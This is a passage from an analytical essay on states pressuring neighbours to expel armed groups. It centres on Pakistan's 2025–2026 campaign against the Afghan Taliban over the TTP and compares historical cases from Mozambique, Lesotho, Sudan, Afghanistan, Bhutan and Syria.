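The UN's mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, documented 499 Afghan civilians killed and 1,216 wounded by the cross-border fighting between October 2025 and the end of June 2026, Becatoros reported. It counted 57 killed and 342 injured from April to June, according to ANI's *UN Documents 399 Afghan Civilian Casualties* (2026), so 442 of the deaths came in the first six months. UNAMA has no mandate to count casualties in Pakistan, and Pakistan has published no overall figure for its own civilians killed in the fighting.

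The parties often disagree about who died. After Pakistani strikes on Kunar and Helmand provinces around the start of October 2026, UNAMA reported at least ten civilians killed, mostly children. The Taliban said nine civilians had died, and Pakistan said it had killed 22 militants (Khaama Press' *UNAMA Says 10 Civilians Killed in Pakistani Airstrikes on Afghanistan*). Pakistan's 22 may include some of the people UNAMA and the Taliban counted as civilians, or they may all be different people.

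The Monitoring Team estimated that the border closure was costing the Afghan economy about $1 million a day in November 2025. That rate would add up to about $365 million over a full year, but the daily loss has probably fallen as traders found other routes. Pakistani exporters have lost the use of the same crossings.

Pakistan's main losses come from the attacks it is trying to stop. The Pakistan Institute for Conflict and Security Studies, a think tank in Islamabad, counted 2,786 deaths from militant violence and operations against militants in the first seven months of 2026. Of these, 1,857 were militants and 929 were civilians, security personnel or members of local peace committees, according to Arab News' *UN says Taliban support fueled deadlier attacks in Pakistan* (2026). Hussain cites a Pakistani tally that attributes 1,327 deaths in 2026, up to early October, to terrorism from Afghan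 soil. At the institute's monthly rate, all militant violence would have killed about 1,240 non-militants by then. The tally therefore seems to attribute nearly all of Pakistan's militant violence to Afghanistan, including any attacks planned and carried out entirely inside Pakistan.

### Have the attacks fallen?

TTP attacks have risen steeply. ACLED, a research project that records political violence, attributed 118 attacks to the TTP in 2022 and 838 in 2025, according to Khaama Press' *Pakistan Arrests Former Afghan Soldier Over Suicide Attack Plot*. The Monitoring Team's thirty-seventh report uses a much broader count of more than 3,500 in 2025, including over 2,100 in the second half of the year, according to the Daily Times (2026). The two counts can't be combined, but both rose as the pressure increased.

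The rise in attacks does not show that Pakistan's pressure caused them. Pakistan bombs Afghanistan because attacks have increased, so bombing and attacks would rise together even if the bombing prevented some attacks. No one can observe how many attacks the TTP would have carried out if Pakistan had done nothing. But if the strikes strongly restrained the TTP, the effect should have been visible by the summer of 2026. Instead, July, the month after the strikes of 28 June, was the deadliest month for Pakistan's security forces since 2023.

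### What Kabul has done

Afghan officials have conceded nothing in public. The Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, rejected the Monitoring Team's August report and said the TTP operates in Pakistan (Ariana News' *Mujahid rejects UN sanctions monitoring team's report on foreign militant groups*). In October he said Kabul had no interest in destabilising Pakistan and no means to do it (Associated Press' *Pakistan urges Afghanistan to act against militants and denies recruiting Afghan fighters*, 2026). Hussain reports that Taliban officials have admitted the TTP's presence in private talks, some with mediators present, and promised to act, but then delayed. That claim comes from the Pakistani side. If true, Kabul would be acting as Syria's government did when it kept denying that Öcalan was in Damascus while negotiating over him.

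The better evidence of a response is in the Monitoring Team's August 2026 report, which covers mid-December to early June. According to Arab News, the monitors found that the Taliban had moved about 2,000 TTP fighters and relatives from the border further into Afghanistan to rein in the group. Akhundzada had also reportedly warned the TTP's leaders through back channels to stop attacking Pakistan or risk losing Taliban support. The TTP nevertheless launched a spring campaign, "Operation Khyber", in March, and the monitors found that the Taliban continued to support the group.

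Moving fighters away from the border meets, at most, the lowest demand on the ladder, which is to stop the attacks. The figure of 2,000 also includes families. If each fighter brought three relatives, Kabul moved only 500 fighters, a twelfth of the TTP's estimated strength. The failed warning is harder to interpret. Akhundzada may not have meant it, or he may have less control over the TTP than Pakistan assumes. In either case, the TTP defied him without visible consequences.

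*Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure* (Yousaf, 2026), a Pakistani newspaper article based on unnamed sources in Islamabad, reports further signs of movement by the Taliban in November 2026, including the detention of some TTP members. The sources confirmed the detentions but did not know how the members were being held or for how long. They said the detentions might be cosmetic, and one wondered whether they were "just an eyewash". These sources have an interest in showing that Pakistan's policy works, so their doubts are more persuasive than their optimism.

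The other sign was a speech by Akhundzada, who rarely leaves Kandahar. After three days in Kabul, he travelled to Maidan Wardak province on 19 November. According to accounts shared in Taliban messaging groups, he complained of fighters who left their areas for jihad without his permission, told officials to bring them back, and said such men could no longer claim to belong to the Islamic Emirate, the Taliban's name for their state.

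Pakistani officials thought this might be an order not to attack their country. But Akhundzada stressed obedience throughout the tour. At Kabul University he compared Muslims under their leader to a flock that nobody else may approach, according to Cooperativa's *Líder talibán pide "moldear la mente de los jóvenes* (2026). The Taliban's Afghan opponents think he was worried about unrest at home (Afghanistan International's *Akhundzada Wants Subordinates, Not Partners In Power, Say Resistance Groups*), though they too have a motive for saying so. The order may have been about discipline within his own movement. It could still help Pakistan if Taliban officials enforce it, because many of the men crossing the border are reportedly Afghans.

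### Why a united government may still refuse

The Taliban government has the regime strength that Pearlman and Atzili consider necessary for coercion to work. In the sixteenth report, the monitors described its rule as largely unchallenged. Its ban on growing opium poppies has held for three years, and cultivation in 2025 was more than 95 per cent below its 2022 peak. Raza Muhammad, a retired Pakistani general whom Hussain quotes, says Akhundzada could end the problem with a single religious decree and an order to his intelligence service.

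Unlike the poppy farmers, the TTP are armed allies of the Taliban with friends in the government. According to Hassan Khan, a Pakistani commentator whom Hussain also quotes, the TTP is deeply entrenched among the Taliban's second- and third-tier commanders, and Taliban leaders fear that acting against it could turn their own fighters against them. Some TTP training centres are reportedly under the influence of the Haqqani network, which Pakistan once sheltered. The network's leader, Sirajuddin Haqqani, is now interior minister and has been Akhundzada's most prominent critic within the regime, so a crackdown could mean a fight with him. The monitors wrote that the Taliban prize unity above all else, and that powerful leaders can do as they wish so long as they don't endanger it. The regime's unity may therefore depend partly on not acting against the TTP as Pakistan wants.

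Ideology and wartime loyalties make that order harder still. The TTP is fighting for the kind of state the Taliban have built, and many Taliban commanders owe their survival to TTP members. In 2001 the Taliban lost their government rather than hand over Osama bin Laden, to whom they owed less than they owe the TTP. Their eventual return to power also showed their leaders that a movement can recover from losing a war to a much stronger power.

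They also fear Islamic State, whose regional branch has about 2,000 fighters in Afghanistan, according to the monitors cited in KabulNow's *UN Security Council* (2025). The branch has opportunistic links with both the TTP and disgruntled members of the Taliban. If one in six TTP fighters joined it to escape a crackdown, it would grow by half. It bombed a Kabul restaurant in January 2026, killing 12 people.

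The Taliban provoke Pakistani bombing by protecting the TTP, but attacking it may strengthen Islamic State's branch, which wants to overthrow them. In December 2025 the Monitoring Team judged the dispute over the TTP to be the greatest short-term threat to the regime's stability. In August 2026 it called Islamic State's branch the greatest threat to the Taliban, according to BolNews' *UN Report*. Dar told the Afghan prime minister in July 2025 that the TTP could itself threaten the Taliban one day, but he did not explain why (PTI's *Pakistan urges Afghan Taliban to stop militants from carrying out cross-border attacks* (2026)).

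Much of Pakistan's punishment also falls on people whose approval the Taliban do not seek, such as deportees, traders and villagers near the border. The harm to Afghanistan is large, but the part that matters to its rulers, and so to the inequality given earlier, may be much smaller. Foreign Minister Amir Khan Muttaqi said in late November that the Taliban were being patient and expected to prevail in the long run, according to Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television channel.

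Pakistan has also done little to assure the Taliban that expelling the TTP would end the pressure. In October the former American envoy Zalmay Khalilzad cited reports that Pakistan was arming Afghans to fight the Taliban. He gave no evidence and Pakistan denied the claim, but if Akhundzada believes it, he has reason to think that Pakistan would keep trying to remove him even if he expelled the TTP. Pakistan has not offered him partial relief for partial steps either. Yousaf's sources say it will keep up the pressure until it sees clear and verifiable action. Reopening one border crossing in exchange for access to the detainees would test both governments at little risk.

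### What would count as success

Kabul can hardly expel the TTP in the ordinary sense, because the group's members are mostly Pakistanis, few other countries would accept them, and driving them over the nearest border would put them in Pakistan. For Pakistan's pressure to succeed, the Afghan Taliban would have to disarm or imprison the members, hand over the group's leaders, or keep the members far from the border under some form of outside supervision.

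The detentions are easiest to check. If Kabul names the men and still holds them in mid-2027, or sends some to Pakistan for trial, the November steps were real. Quiet releases would suggest the opposite, as they did when Pakistan repeatedly detained and freed Hafiz Saeed. Another sign of real action would be a finding in the Monitoring Team's next reports that TTP leaders have lost their guesthouses, passes and weapons permits. Public anger from the TTP towards Kabul, or TTP defections to Islamic State, would be grim but strong evidence, because the Afghan Taliban would hardly accept either for show.

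A drop in attacks over the winter would prove little. A fairer test would compare March to September 2027 with the same months of 2026, which included the TTP's spring campaign. Even then, attacks could fall because Pakistan's army had killed so many militants at home. Pakistani officials say that Afghans make up around 70 per cent of the fighters who cross the border. They also say they identified more than 260 Afghans among the militants killed in 2026. Both numbers should fall if Akhundzada's order takes effect and Pakistan keeps counting in the same way.

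A Taliban crackdown on the TTP would show that Pakistan's pressure had worked only if the pressure caused it. If the Taliban turned on the TTP after its fighters attacked them or joined their enemies, the case would resemble Jordan in 1970, where the threat to the king mattered more than Israeli reprisals. An agreement in which Kabul gave up TTP commanders and Pakistan reopened the border and stopped its air strikes would be much better evidence that coercion had worked. In late November 2026, Pakistani sources and Muttaqi both said that no talks on such an agreement were taking place.

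## Do other cases and larger data sets show the same pattern?

Pakistan has mostly used bombing and a closed border against a host that feels bound to its guests. Other coercers have used different methods: South Africa fought a proxy war in Mozambique and blockaded Lesotho, the UN Security Council isolated Sudan and then the Taliban, and India spent years persuading Bhutan. Four of these five hosts removed at least some of the people they were pressed to expel. These are well-known cases with contrasting methods, not a random sample, so they don't give a success rate. They do test whether the explanations that fit Syria, Jordan and Pakistan work elsewhere.

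### Mozambique and the Nkomati Accord

After Mozambique became independent in 1975, its ruling party, FRELIMO, let the African National Congress (ANC) send people and weapons through the country into South Africa. South Africa responded by backing RENAMO, a Mozambican rebel group that had started in 1977 with sponsorship from Rhodesia's intelligence service. South African military intelligence took over arming the group when white rule in Rhodesia ended in 1980. The rebels wrecked railways, schools and clinics. South African forces also attacked ANC houses near Maputo, the capital, with commandos in January 1981 and aircraft in May 1983. By then Mozambique was also suffering a famine.

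On 16 March 1984 Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, and South Africa's prime minister, P. W. Botha, signed the Nkomati Accord at the border. Each government promised to stop anyone from using its territory to attack the other, and a joint commission would hear complaints. In effect, Machel agreed to close the ANC's route through Mozambique in exchange for Botha ending his support for RENAMO. Mozambican police searched ANC houses within days, several hundred members left, and the ANC kept only a mission of ten people in Maputo.

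South Africa broke its promise. Its army had given RENAMO a stock of weapons shortly before the signing and kept supplying it afterwards. In August 1985 Zimbabwean and Mozambican troops captured RENAMO's main base, in the Gorongosa district, and found diaries that recorded its contacts with the South African military. South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, admitted some breaches but called them technical. The war lasted until 1992.

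South African pressure clearly caused Mozambique to expel the ANC. FRELIMO sympathised with the ANC, which posed no danger to it, and Machel had no reason to send the ANC away except South Africa's war. Pearlman and Atzili's theory fits this case less well, because Mozambique's government did not control much of the countryside. But the ANC's few hundred exiles in Maputo depended on that government for houses and papers, which is the kind of leverage Sobelman has in mind.

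Machel must have thought that q in the earlier inequality, the chance of harm after compliance, was much lower than p, but it turned out to be nearly as high. He could complain to the commission, but his only real sanction was to let the ANC back in, which would have invited more raids. Botswana and Lesotho had refused to sign similar treaties before the diaries came to light, so South Africa's bad faith at Nkomati can't be the whole reason they refused.

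### Three weeks of blockade in Lesotho

South Africa surrounds Lesotho. In the 1980s more than 100,000 men from Lesotho worked in South African mines, and nearly all its fuel and much of its food came through South African border posts. Leabua Jonathan, the prime minister since 1965, let ANC refugees live in the capital, Maseru. South African commandos killed 42 people there in December 1982, 12 of them citizens of Lesotho. Some ANC members left the following year, but Jonathan would not expel the rest.

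On 1 January 1986 South African guards on the Lesotho border began checking traffic so slowly that trade almost stopped, and shops and petrol stations soon ran short of goods and fuel. On 20 January General Justin Lekhanya, the commander of Lesotho's armed forces, overthrew Jonathan. Five days later about 60 ANC members flew out of the country, and South Africa lifted the blockade the same day.

Jonathan never gave in, so the blockade worked by changing who governed. It may not have been the only cause of the coup, because the army also had a quarrel with the youth wing of Jonathan's party, which had armed itself and was becoming a rival force. The blockade probably decided when the soldiers moved, and it certainly explains why expelling the refugees was among the first things Lekhanya did. This carried little risk for him, since 60 exiles could hardly resist an army.

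The blockade also had an advantage over an air strike because South Africa could end it within hours, and Lekhanya could see that relief would follow at once. In Mozambique, South Africa's help to RENAMO was secret, so Machel couldn't tell whether it had stopped.

Lesotho is not the only case of sanctions changing a government. Bapat and colleagues cite two studies, Marinov (2005) and McGillivray and Stam (2004), which found that sanctions can make a change of leader more likely. Bapat and colleagues consider this a danger, because a sudden change can cause instability that strengthens the armed group, or bring in a party that sympathises with it. South Africa avoided this with Lekhanya, through luck or good information. A coup in Lebanon in the 1970s would have been much riskier, because the PLO was strong enough to benefit from the confusion.

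### Why Sudan sent bin Laden away

Osama bin Laden moved to Sudan in 1991 at the invitation of its Islamist rulers. He built roads, farmed and trained followers there. But the UN sanctions of 1996 were about three other men. In June 1995 Egyptian militants tried to kill President Mubarak in Addis Ababa, and Ethiopia said three of the suspects were in Sudan. On 31 January 1996 the Security Council called on Sudan to extradite them and to stop supporting terrorists. In April it told all governments to reduce the staff of Sudan's embassies and limit its officials' travel from 10 May, but it did not restrict Sudan's trade.

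The United States also pressed Sudan over bin Laden. It had listed Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism since 1993, and it withdrew its diplomats from Khartoum in February 1996. In March, American officials gave a Sudanese minister a list of steps that would improve relations, including providing information about bin Laden's followers. Saudi Arabia, which had stripped bin Laden of his citizenship in 1994, also wanted him out of Sudan but refused to take him back. He flew to Afghanistan in May 1996.

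Sudanese officials later said that they had offered to hand Osama bin Laden to the United States. The 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence of such an offer and noted that no American court had indicted him at the time. The United States therefore made the intermediate demand that Sudan expel him, and Sudan did.

The timing suggests that Sudan's isolation was the main cause. Sudan had sheltered bin Laden for over four years, was fighting a costly civil war in its south, and had quarrelled with most of its neighbours. He had become less useful as his money ran down. The government also reportedly owed him large sums for roads he had built, and could more easily avoid paying once he had gone. These reasons are compatible, but without the pressure, his dwindling money would have given Sudan no urgent reason to expel him.

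The Security Council's resolutions demanded that Sudan hand over the three suspects, but it never did, saying it could not find them. The suspects could have told an Ethiopian court who had helped them, whereas bin Laden left without testifying to anybody. Pauly's third fear, that compliance exposes past misdeeds, would explain why Sudan gave up bin Laden more easily, even though he was richer and more famous. The sanctions stayed formally in force until September 2001.

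### The Taliban's refusal, 1998 to 2001

Bin Laden's new hosts, the Taliban, refused every demand to surrender him. They captured Jalalabad, where he was living, in September 1996, and their leader, Mullah Omar, later had him move to Kandahar. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa on 7 August 1998, killing 224 people, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan. Prince Turki, the head of Saudi intelligence, said that Omar had agreed in June 1998 to give bin Laden up but angrily went back on it that September. Saudi Arabia downgraded its relations with the Taliban in response.

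In October 1999 the Security Council demanded that the Taliban hand bin Laden over to a country where he faced trial. When they did not, it grounded most of their airline's foreign flights and froze their funds abroad. In December 2000 it added an arms embargo and told governments to close Taliban offices. The Taliban proposed alternatives, including a trial before Islamic scholars. One of their courts had already cleared bin Laden in November 1998, saying it had received no evidence against him. By a State Department count, American officials raised the matter with the Taliban about 30 times between 1996 and the summer of 2001.

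Sanctions could do little to the Taliban, who had almost no foreign ties. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised their government, and their arms and fuel came mostly from Pakistan. The Taliban also stood to lose a good deal by giving up bin Laden, who brought money and foreign fighters to their war against the Northern Alliance, the last organised opposition. On 9 September 2001 his men killed the alliance's commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud. Omar had also staked his religious standing on refusing to surrender a Muslim guest to non-Muslims. Concessions on other issues did not seem to earn him anything either. He banned poppy growing in July 2000, as foreign governments had wanted, and the second round of sanctions followed five months later, before anyone could see whether the ban was working.

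On 20 September 2001 President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban deliver all al-Qaeda's leaders, free the foreigners they had jailed, close every training camp and let Americans inspect the sites. He ruled out negotiation. The same day, a council of clerics in Kabul recommended that Omar ask bin Laden to leave of his own free will. Such a departure had satisfied Washington in 1996, but it no longer did after the attacks. American bombing began on 7 October, and the Taliban lost their last city, Kandahar, in December. South Asian Voices uses the ultimatum as an example of compellence, but the threat failed and the United States resorted to force.

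Musharraf, under American pressure that same month, had been able to give way in public and secretly keep some of Pakistan's ties to the Taliban. Omar could not cheat in the same way, since the Americans would know whether they held bin Laden, and he had less to protect abroad. His refusal to hand over bin Laden therefore fits an account based on how much a host would lose by complying reasonably well. It fits a theory of regime strength only loosely, because the Taliban could probably have seized bin Laden in 1998, when he had far fewer fighters around him, and chose not to.

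### Bhutan's first military operation in 140 years

During the 1990s the Indian army drove the leaders of two separatist groups, the United Liberation Front of Assam (ULFA) and the National Democratic Front of Bodoland, out of north-eastern India. They set up camps in the forests of southern Bhutan and raided India from there. According to South Asian Voices, Bhutan at first ignored them because they did not threaten it directly, and its army may have been too weak to remove them.

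India told Bhutan that the camps were unacceptable and were harming relations. India had great influence because it bought Bhutan's electricity and paid for much of its development, but it did not cut any of this off. Instead, it trained Bhutan's soldiers. The king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, spent years negotiating with the groups. In 2001 ULFA agreed to close four of its camps, but Bhutan later found that the group had only moved them, much as the PKK had done in the Bekaa valley nine years earlier. The militants were also becoming dangerous to Bhutan, and in December 2000 gunmen in Assam attacked Bhutanese travellers.

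Bhutan's army attacked about 30 militant camps on 15 December 2003 in Operation All Clear. Indian troops closed the border behind the militants and India provided logistical and medical help, but Bhutanese soldiers did the fighting. Within weeks the army had destroyed the camps, and the groups never rebuilt their bases in the country on the same scale.

The article in South Asian Voices counts the Bhutan case as successful triadic coercion of a strong, friendly regime and concludes that regime strength decides the outcome. Its own account leaves room to doubt both claims. It reports that India used neither force nor economic sanctions, so the case fits Pearlman and Atzili's definition only if the possibility that India might act alone counts as a threat. It also reports that Bhutan first had to build up its army and political resolve, which India's aid and patience made possible. Regime strength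 therefore mattered, but it was partly a result of India's policy.

India's influence and the danger to Bhutan both grew after 1999, so we can't separate their effects using a single case. A larger host might have used the negotiations as cover for doing nothing. Bhutan had no dispute with India in which the militants were useful, so its foreign policy loss from acting (F in the inequality) was close to zero or even negative. The risk of a fight at home held it back, and Indian aid lowered that risk.

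### What the larger studies count

No data set records every request to expel an armed group together with the host's answer. The closest is a count by Bapat and colleagues from the Threat and Imposition of Sanctions data, covering 1945 to 2005. Governments threatened hosts of transnational terrorists with sanctions in 25 cases and imposed them in 15. Four of those 15, or 27 per cent, had a positive outcome. That is a small number of successes, and because the coercer had also threatened or used force in each one, it is unclear what the sanctions added.

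If every imposition began as a threat, ten of the 25 threats ended without sanctions, either because the host gave way or because the coercer dropped the matter. The success rate would be 56 per cent (14 in 25) if all ten were successes and 16 per cent if none were. The rate also depends on which demand a researcher codes, since pressure on Sudan got bin Laden out but never got the three suspects handed over.

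A formal model in the same article helps explain why coercers struggle to choose their targets. A group has a chance p of forcing its enemy to make concessions, and the state where it lives has a capacity b between 1 and 2. If that state sponsors the group, the chance rises to bp. If it works against the group, the chance falls to p/b. With p at 0.3 and b at 1.5, the group's chance is 0.45 with sponsorship and 0.2 with opposition, so the government's position matters a great deal. At b = 1 the chance is 0.3 either way, so the coercer gains nothing by punishing a government that weak. Pearlman and Atzili reach a similar conclusion in a different way.

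Most other studies are about when rebels on foreign soil lead to conflict between states, not when hosts comply with demands to expel them. Using cross-national data and case studies, Salehyan (2009) argued in *Rebels Without Borders* that rebels based abroad can worsen or even create hostility between governments, as well as profit from it. Some of the hostility a coercer meets may therefore result from the group's presence. As with Schultz's findings on rebel support, the causal direction is hard to establish.

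Gold's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Foreign Policy Revisionism in the Post-WWII Era*, covers military disputes over non-state actors between 1993 and 2001. He separated active support, where a government knowingly helps a group, from what he calls de facto support, where it doesn't know that the group is operating on its territory. Both made conflict more likely, and active support had the larger effect. The effect of de facto support is consistent with the view that coercers often threaten governments that are not choosing to help. Rivalry and an imbalance of power also raised the risk of conflict, while economic interdependence did not.

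Gold's data cover only nine years. They also measure conflict, so a host that complied after one telephone call looks the same as a host that nobody pressed. India's long effort in Bhutan would hardly register, though Bhutan listened partly because it depended on India. That Gold found no effect for interdependence is therefore weak evidence about whether states can use it to pressure hosts.

A third kind of study is about the groups themselves. For *A blessing or a curse?* (2012), Carter collected new data on what helps terrorist groups survive. Resources from a state sponsor helped a group hold together, but if the sponsor also gave it a safe haven, the state under attack was more likely to destroy it by force. This could be because a group in a known location is easier to find, or because a sponsor that fears retaliation has a motive to betray it. In either case, pressure would sometimes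 work without any visible expulsion. Survival is also a poor measure of whether a host complied, since an expelled group may survive elsewhere for decades. Schultz's study of agreements, discussed earlier, comes closer to what a coercer wants to know.

### The hosts that never enter the data

A government that expels a few exiles after a private conversation with its neighbour's ambassador leaves almost no trace. Swaziland, now Eswatini, was nearly such a case. It signed a secret security agreement with South Africa in February 1982 and began acting against the ANC, but the two governments made the agreement public only in March 1984, after the Nkomati Accord. Had they kept it secret, a researcher counting South African threats would have recorded Mozambique and Lesotho, which held out longer, and missed Swaziland, which gave in early.

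Research on sanctions had the same problem. According to Bapat and colleagues, early studies looked only at sanctions that governments had imposed, and so found that sanctions rarely worked. A target that lets sanctions be imposed has usually already decided to endure them rather than change its policy. Once researchers included threats that never led to sanctions, sanctions appeared more effective, especially costly ones and those backed by several countries or an international institution.

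Data on the groups are selective as well. Rubin and Malone, in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, point out that earlier data sets included only groups that were already fighting at a significant level, so nobody could use them to learn which groups reach that level. The data therefore probably miss small groups that a host expelled before they grew dangerous, when removal was easiest.

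Coercers add to the distortion by saving their harshest threats for the hosts least likely to comply. Suppose there are 100 willing hosts and 100 reluctant ones, and a threat raises the chance of compliance from 80 to 90 per cent among the willing and from 10 to 30 per cent among the reluctant. The coercer threatens 10 of the willing hosts, because a request is usually enough for them, and 90 of the reluctant ones. On average, 36 of the 100 threatened hosts would comply, compared with 73 of the 100 others, so threats would appear to reduce compliance even though they raise it in both groups.

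| | Hosts that comply after a threat | Hosts that comply without one |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | 9 of 10 | 72 of 90 |
| Reluctant | 27 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| Total | 36 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

Threats raise the chance of compliance for every host, but the totals alone make them appear to halve it. Researchers could avoid this error if they could tell willing hosts from reluctant ones in advance, but hosts conceal how willing they are, as Syria did for nineteen years.

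Selection models can partly correct for missing cases. Gold's dissertation applies them to its data on foreign support and terrorism, to jointly estimate whether a case enters the sample and what happens if it does. These models can account for cases that the researcher knows dropped out, but not for private requests that were never reported or hosts that expelled a group because they guessed a request was coming. Opened diplomatic archives might reveal such cases, especially among friendly governments, where unpublicized successes are likely to be.

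Comparing the same host at different times, as Fraiman did, leaves fewer hidden differences that could explain why it complied. Syria refused in 1996 and complied in 1998 under the same ruler, facing the same coercer over the same group. Case studies have their own bias, though, because historians write about dramatic expulsions more often than about uneventful refusals. That bias makes pressure look more effective, whereas missing the quiet successes makes it look less effective, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

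The five cases can't answer this question, but among them harsher pressure did not reliably bring better results. The Taliban faced the gravest threat and refused, while Bhutan, under the mildest pressure, fought the militants itself.

| Host and year | Lever | Outcome | How far the lever explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique, 1984 | Proxy war and raids, with a promise to stop | Removed most ANC members; South Africa kept arming RENAMO | Almost entirely |
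| Lesotho, 1986 | Border blockade | New military rulers removed about 60 ANC members within days | Largely, though the army had its own reasons for the coup |
| Sudan, 1996 | Diplomatic isolation and mild UN sanctions | Bin Laden left; Sudan never extradited the three suspects | Probably the main cause, helped by his shrinking usefulness |
| Taliban, 1998 to 2001 | Missile strikes, UN sanctions, then an ultimatum | Refused until the American-led war removed them from power | Coercion failed |
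| Bhutan, 2003 | Persuasion, military aid and economic dependence | Destroyed the camps with its own army | Partly; the militants had also become a danger to Bhutan |

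## What happened to the groups after they were expelled?

Sudan expelled bin Laden in May 1996, as the United States wanted. Five years later he organised the September 11 attacks from Afghanistan. Displacing a group can leave the coercer in more danger even if the old host complies. Turkey fared better after Syria expelled Öcalan in 1998, largely because no government would openly take him in.

### Öcalan's 129 days

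According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öcalan v. Turkey* (2003), Öcalan left Syria on 9 October 1998 and landed the same day in Greece, where officials gave him two hours to leave. The next day he flew to Moscow on an aircraft chartered by the Greek secret services. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, accepted his request for asylum, but the prime minister did not carry out its decision. On 12 November he went to Rome. Italy put him under house arrest and refused to extradite him to Turkey, but it also denied him refugee status and pressed him to leave.

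After another day or two in Russia, Öcalan returned to Greece, and on 2 February 1999 he flew to Kenya, where the Greek ambassador put him up in his residence. Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassy in Nairobi six months earlier, and Kenya's foreign minister called Öcalan's presence a major security risk. On 15 February Kenyan officials came to take him to the airport. The ambassador had told him that he could go where he liked and that the Netherlands would accept him. Instead, his car left the convoy and took him to an aircraft where Turkish officials were waiting. Kenya denied any part in the arrest, although according to the court a Kenyan official was driving the car. According to *Syria and Turkey* (Cagaptay, 2012), the Americans also helped.

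Syria had sheltered Öcalan because he was useful in its disputes with Turkey. Russia and Italy had less use for him and more to lose by keeping him. Greece had its own disputes with Turkey but would help him only in secret. So Turkey was able to capture him, although Syria had refused to promise to extradite him. Turkey also needed some luck, because if the Russian prime minister had let Öcalan stay, as the Duma wanted, Öcalan might have run the PKK from Moscow for years.

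Öcalan's capture mattered because he ran the PKK personally. He told a Turkish judge that he gave final approval to its decisions. He kept much of that authority in prison, where he is serving a life sentence, and the PKK observed a unilateral ceasefire until 2004. Most of its fighters moved to the Qandil mountains of northern Iraq on his orders, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Is Syria Cooperating Militarily with Turkey Against the PKK?* (2010). The PKK already had camps in northern Iraq, where Iraqi Kurdish parties governed and Baghdad had little control, so its fighters found a new refuge far more easily than Öcalan did.

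### How long Syria kept its word

Turkish officers checked Syria's compliance after 1998 and confirmed that it had stopped harbouring the PKK, Cagaptay writes. *The End of Pax Adana* (Cagaptay and Evans, 2012) reports that Syria closed the group's bases and jailed hundreds of its members. After Bashar al-Assad took power in 2000, Syria handed dozens of PKK leaders to Turkey, according to Al Majalla's *Back to Qandil*. That went beyond what Syria had promised at Adana.

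Fear of Turkey was probably not the only reason Syria kept acting against the PKK. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 strengthened an autonomous Kurdish region next door, and in 2004 unrest broke out among Syria's own Kurds in Qamishli. The PKK had founded a Syrian party, the PYD, in September 2003, and Syria arrested hundreds of its members. Some reports of Syria's cooperation with Turkey were inflated. In July 2010 Turkey's state news agency announced 400 arrests and 11 PKK deaths in joint operations the month before. A PYD member told Jamestown that the 400 arrests had been made over three years, and the PKK denied that any clashes had occurred. Even so, the arrests are strong evidence that Syria was still acting against the group twelve years after Adana.

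The PKK resumed its war from Iraq in 2004, even though Syria was by then cooperating with Turkey and Iran had cut ties with the group in 2003. Losing both sponsors weakened the PKK but did not stop it, because it still had a refuge in Iraq's mountains.

Syria's compliance ended after the uprising against Assad began in the spring of 2011. Turkey sided with the opposition and sheltered members of the Free Syrian Army, an armed rebel group, which made Turkey a host state too. Assad then let the PKK and the PYD operate again. In March 2012 the PKK reportedly moved between 1,500 and 2,000 of its nearly 5,000 fighters from Qandil into Syria. Cagaptay writes that Assad could use them to put down Kurdish demonstrations, split the Kurdish opposition, and make a Turkish invasion harder.

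Turkish intelligence claimed that Assad had let the PKK back in before the uprising. But it made that claim after the two governments had fallen out, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the arrests of 2010. Syria therefore seems to have kept its main promise for about twelve years, from late 1998 to 2011, far longer than any of its earlier ones. F in the earlier inequality had risen again, since Assad once more wanted a way to hurt Turkey. A Turkish threat also meant less to a ruler already fighting for survival.

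### A larger sanctuary, then a dissolution

The PKK's second stay in Syria became far more dangerous to Turkey than the first. The Syrian Kurdish militia the PKK had helped create became the core of the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which the United States built up from 2015 to fight Islamic State. At its peak the SDF held a third of Syria. Porter writes in *What the SDF's retreat in Syria means for Turkey* that Washington spent a billion dollars on it over a decade. Turkey could hardly threaten war against a host protected by Turkey's most powerful ally, and it resorted to invading parts of the north, as in 2019.

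The war inside Turkey also resumed when a truce that began in 2013 collapsed in July 2015. The fighting has killed about 7,000 people since, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict Between Turkey and Armed Kurdish Groups*. Turkey pushed most of the fighters out of its cities and built a network of military posts in northern Iraq.

In October 2024 Devlet Bahçeli, a Turkish ultranationalist leader and an ally of President Erdoğan, suggested that Öcalan might win leniency by calling on the PKK to disband. Öcalan made the call on 27 February 2025, the PKK declared a ceasefire on 1 March, and in May its leaders voted to dissolve it. Assad had fallen in December 2024, and Syria's new government was friendly to Turkey.

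The Syrian government fought the SDF in January 2026 and quickly drove it back. An agreement of 18 January committed the SDF to remove all non-Syrian members of the PKK from the country, according to Syria Direct's *Caught between Damascus and Qandil, SDF integration hangs in the balance* (2026). A Western official cited by Al Majalla expected about 1,000 people to leave, but the first reports confirmed far fewer. Bianet's *Suriyeli olmayan en az 100 militan Kandil’e çekildi* (2026), relaying Al-Monitor, reported that at least 100 had crossed into Iraq, and Al-Monitor's sources said the transfer was continuing. One of those who left was the senior commander Bahoz Erdal, whom the clause did not cover because he was born in Syria. In August the SDF's commander announced that it would dissolve, according to Al-Monitor's *Syrian Democratic Forces, tip of the spear in anti-jihadist fight, to dissolve*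 (2026).

The fighters who left Syria went to Qandil, as most of the PKK had done after 1998, but this time the group was also giving up camps in Iraq. According to Turkish security sources, it left four cave bases near the Turkish border on 8 October (Hürriyet Daily News, *PKK withdraws from four bases in northern Iraq*, 2026) and 14 more in November (Arab News, *Turkiye says PKK have evacuated 14 more northern Iraq bases*). Sibel Düz, a researcher at a think tank close to the Turkish government, warned that leaving a position is not disarmament and might be a tactical retreat (Daily Sabah, *PKK takes small step but terror-free Türkiye still in progress*).

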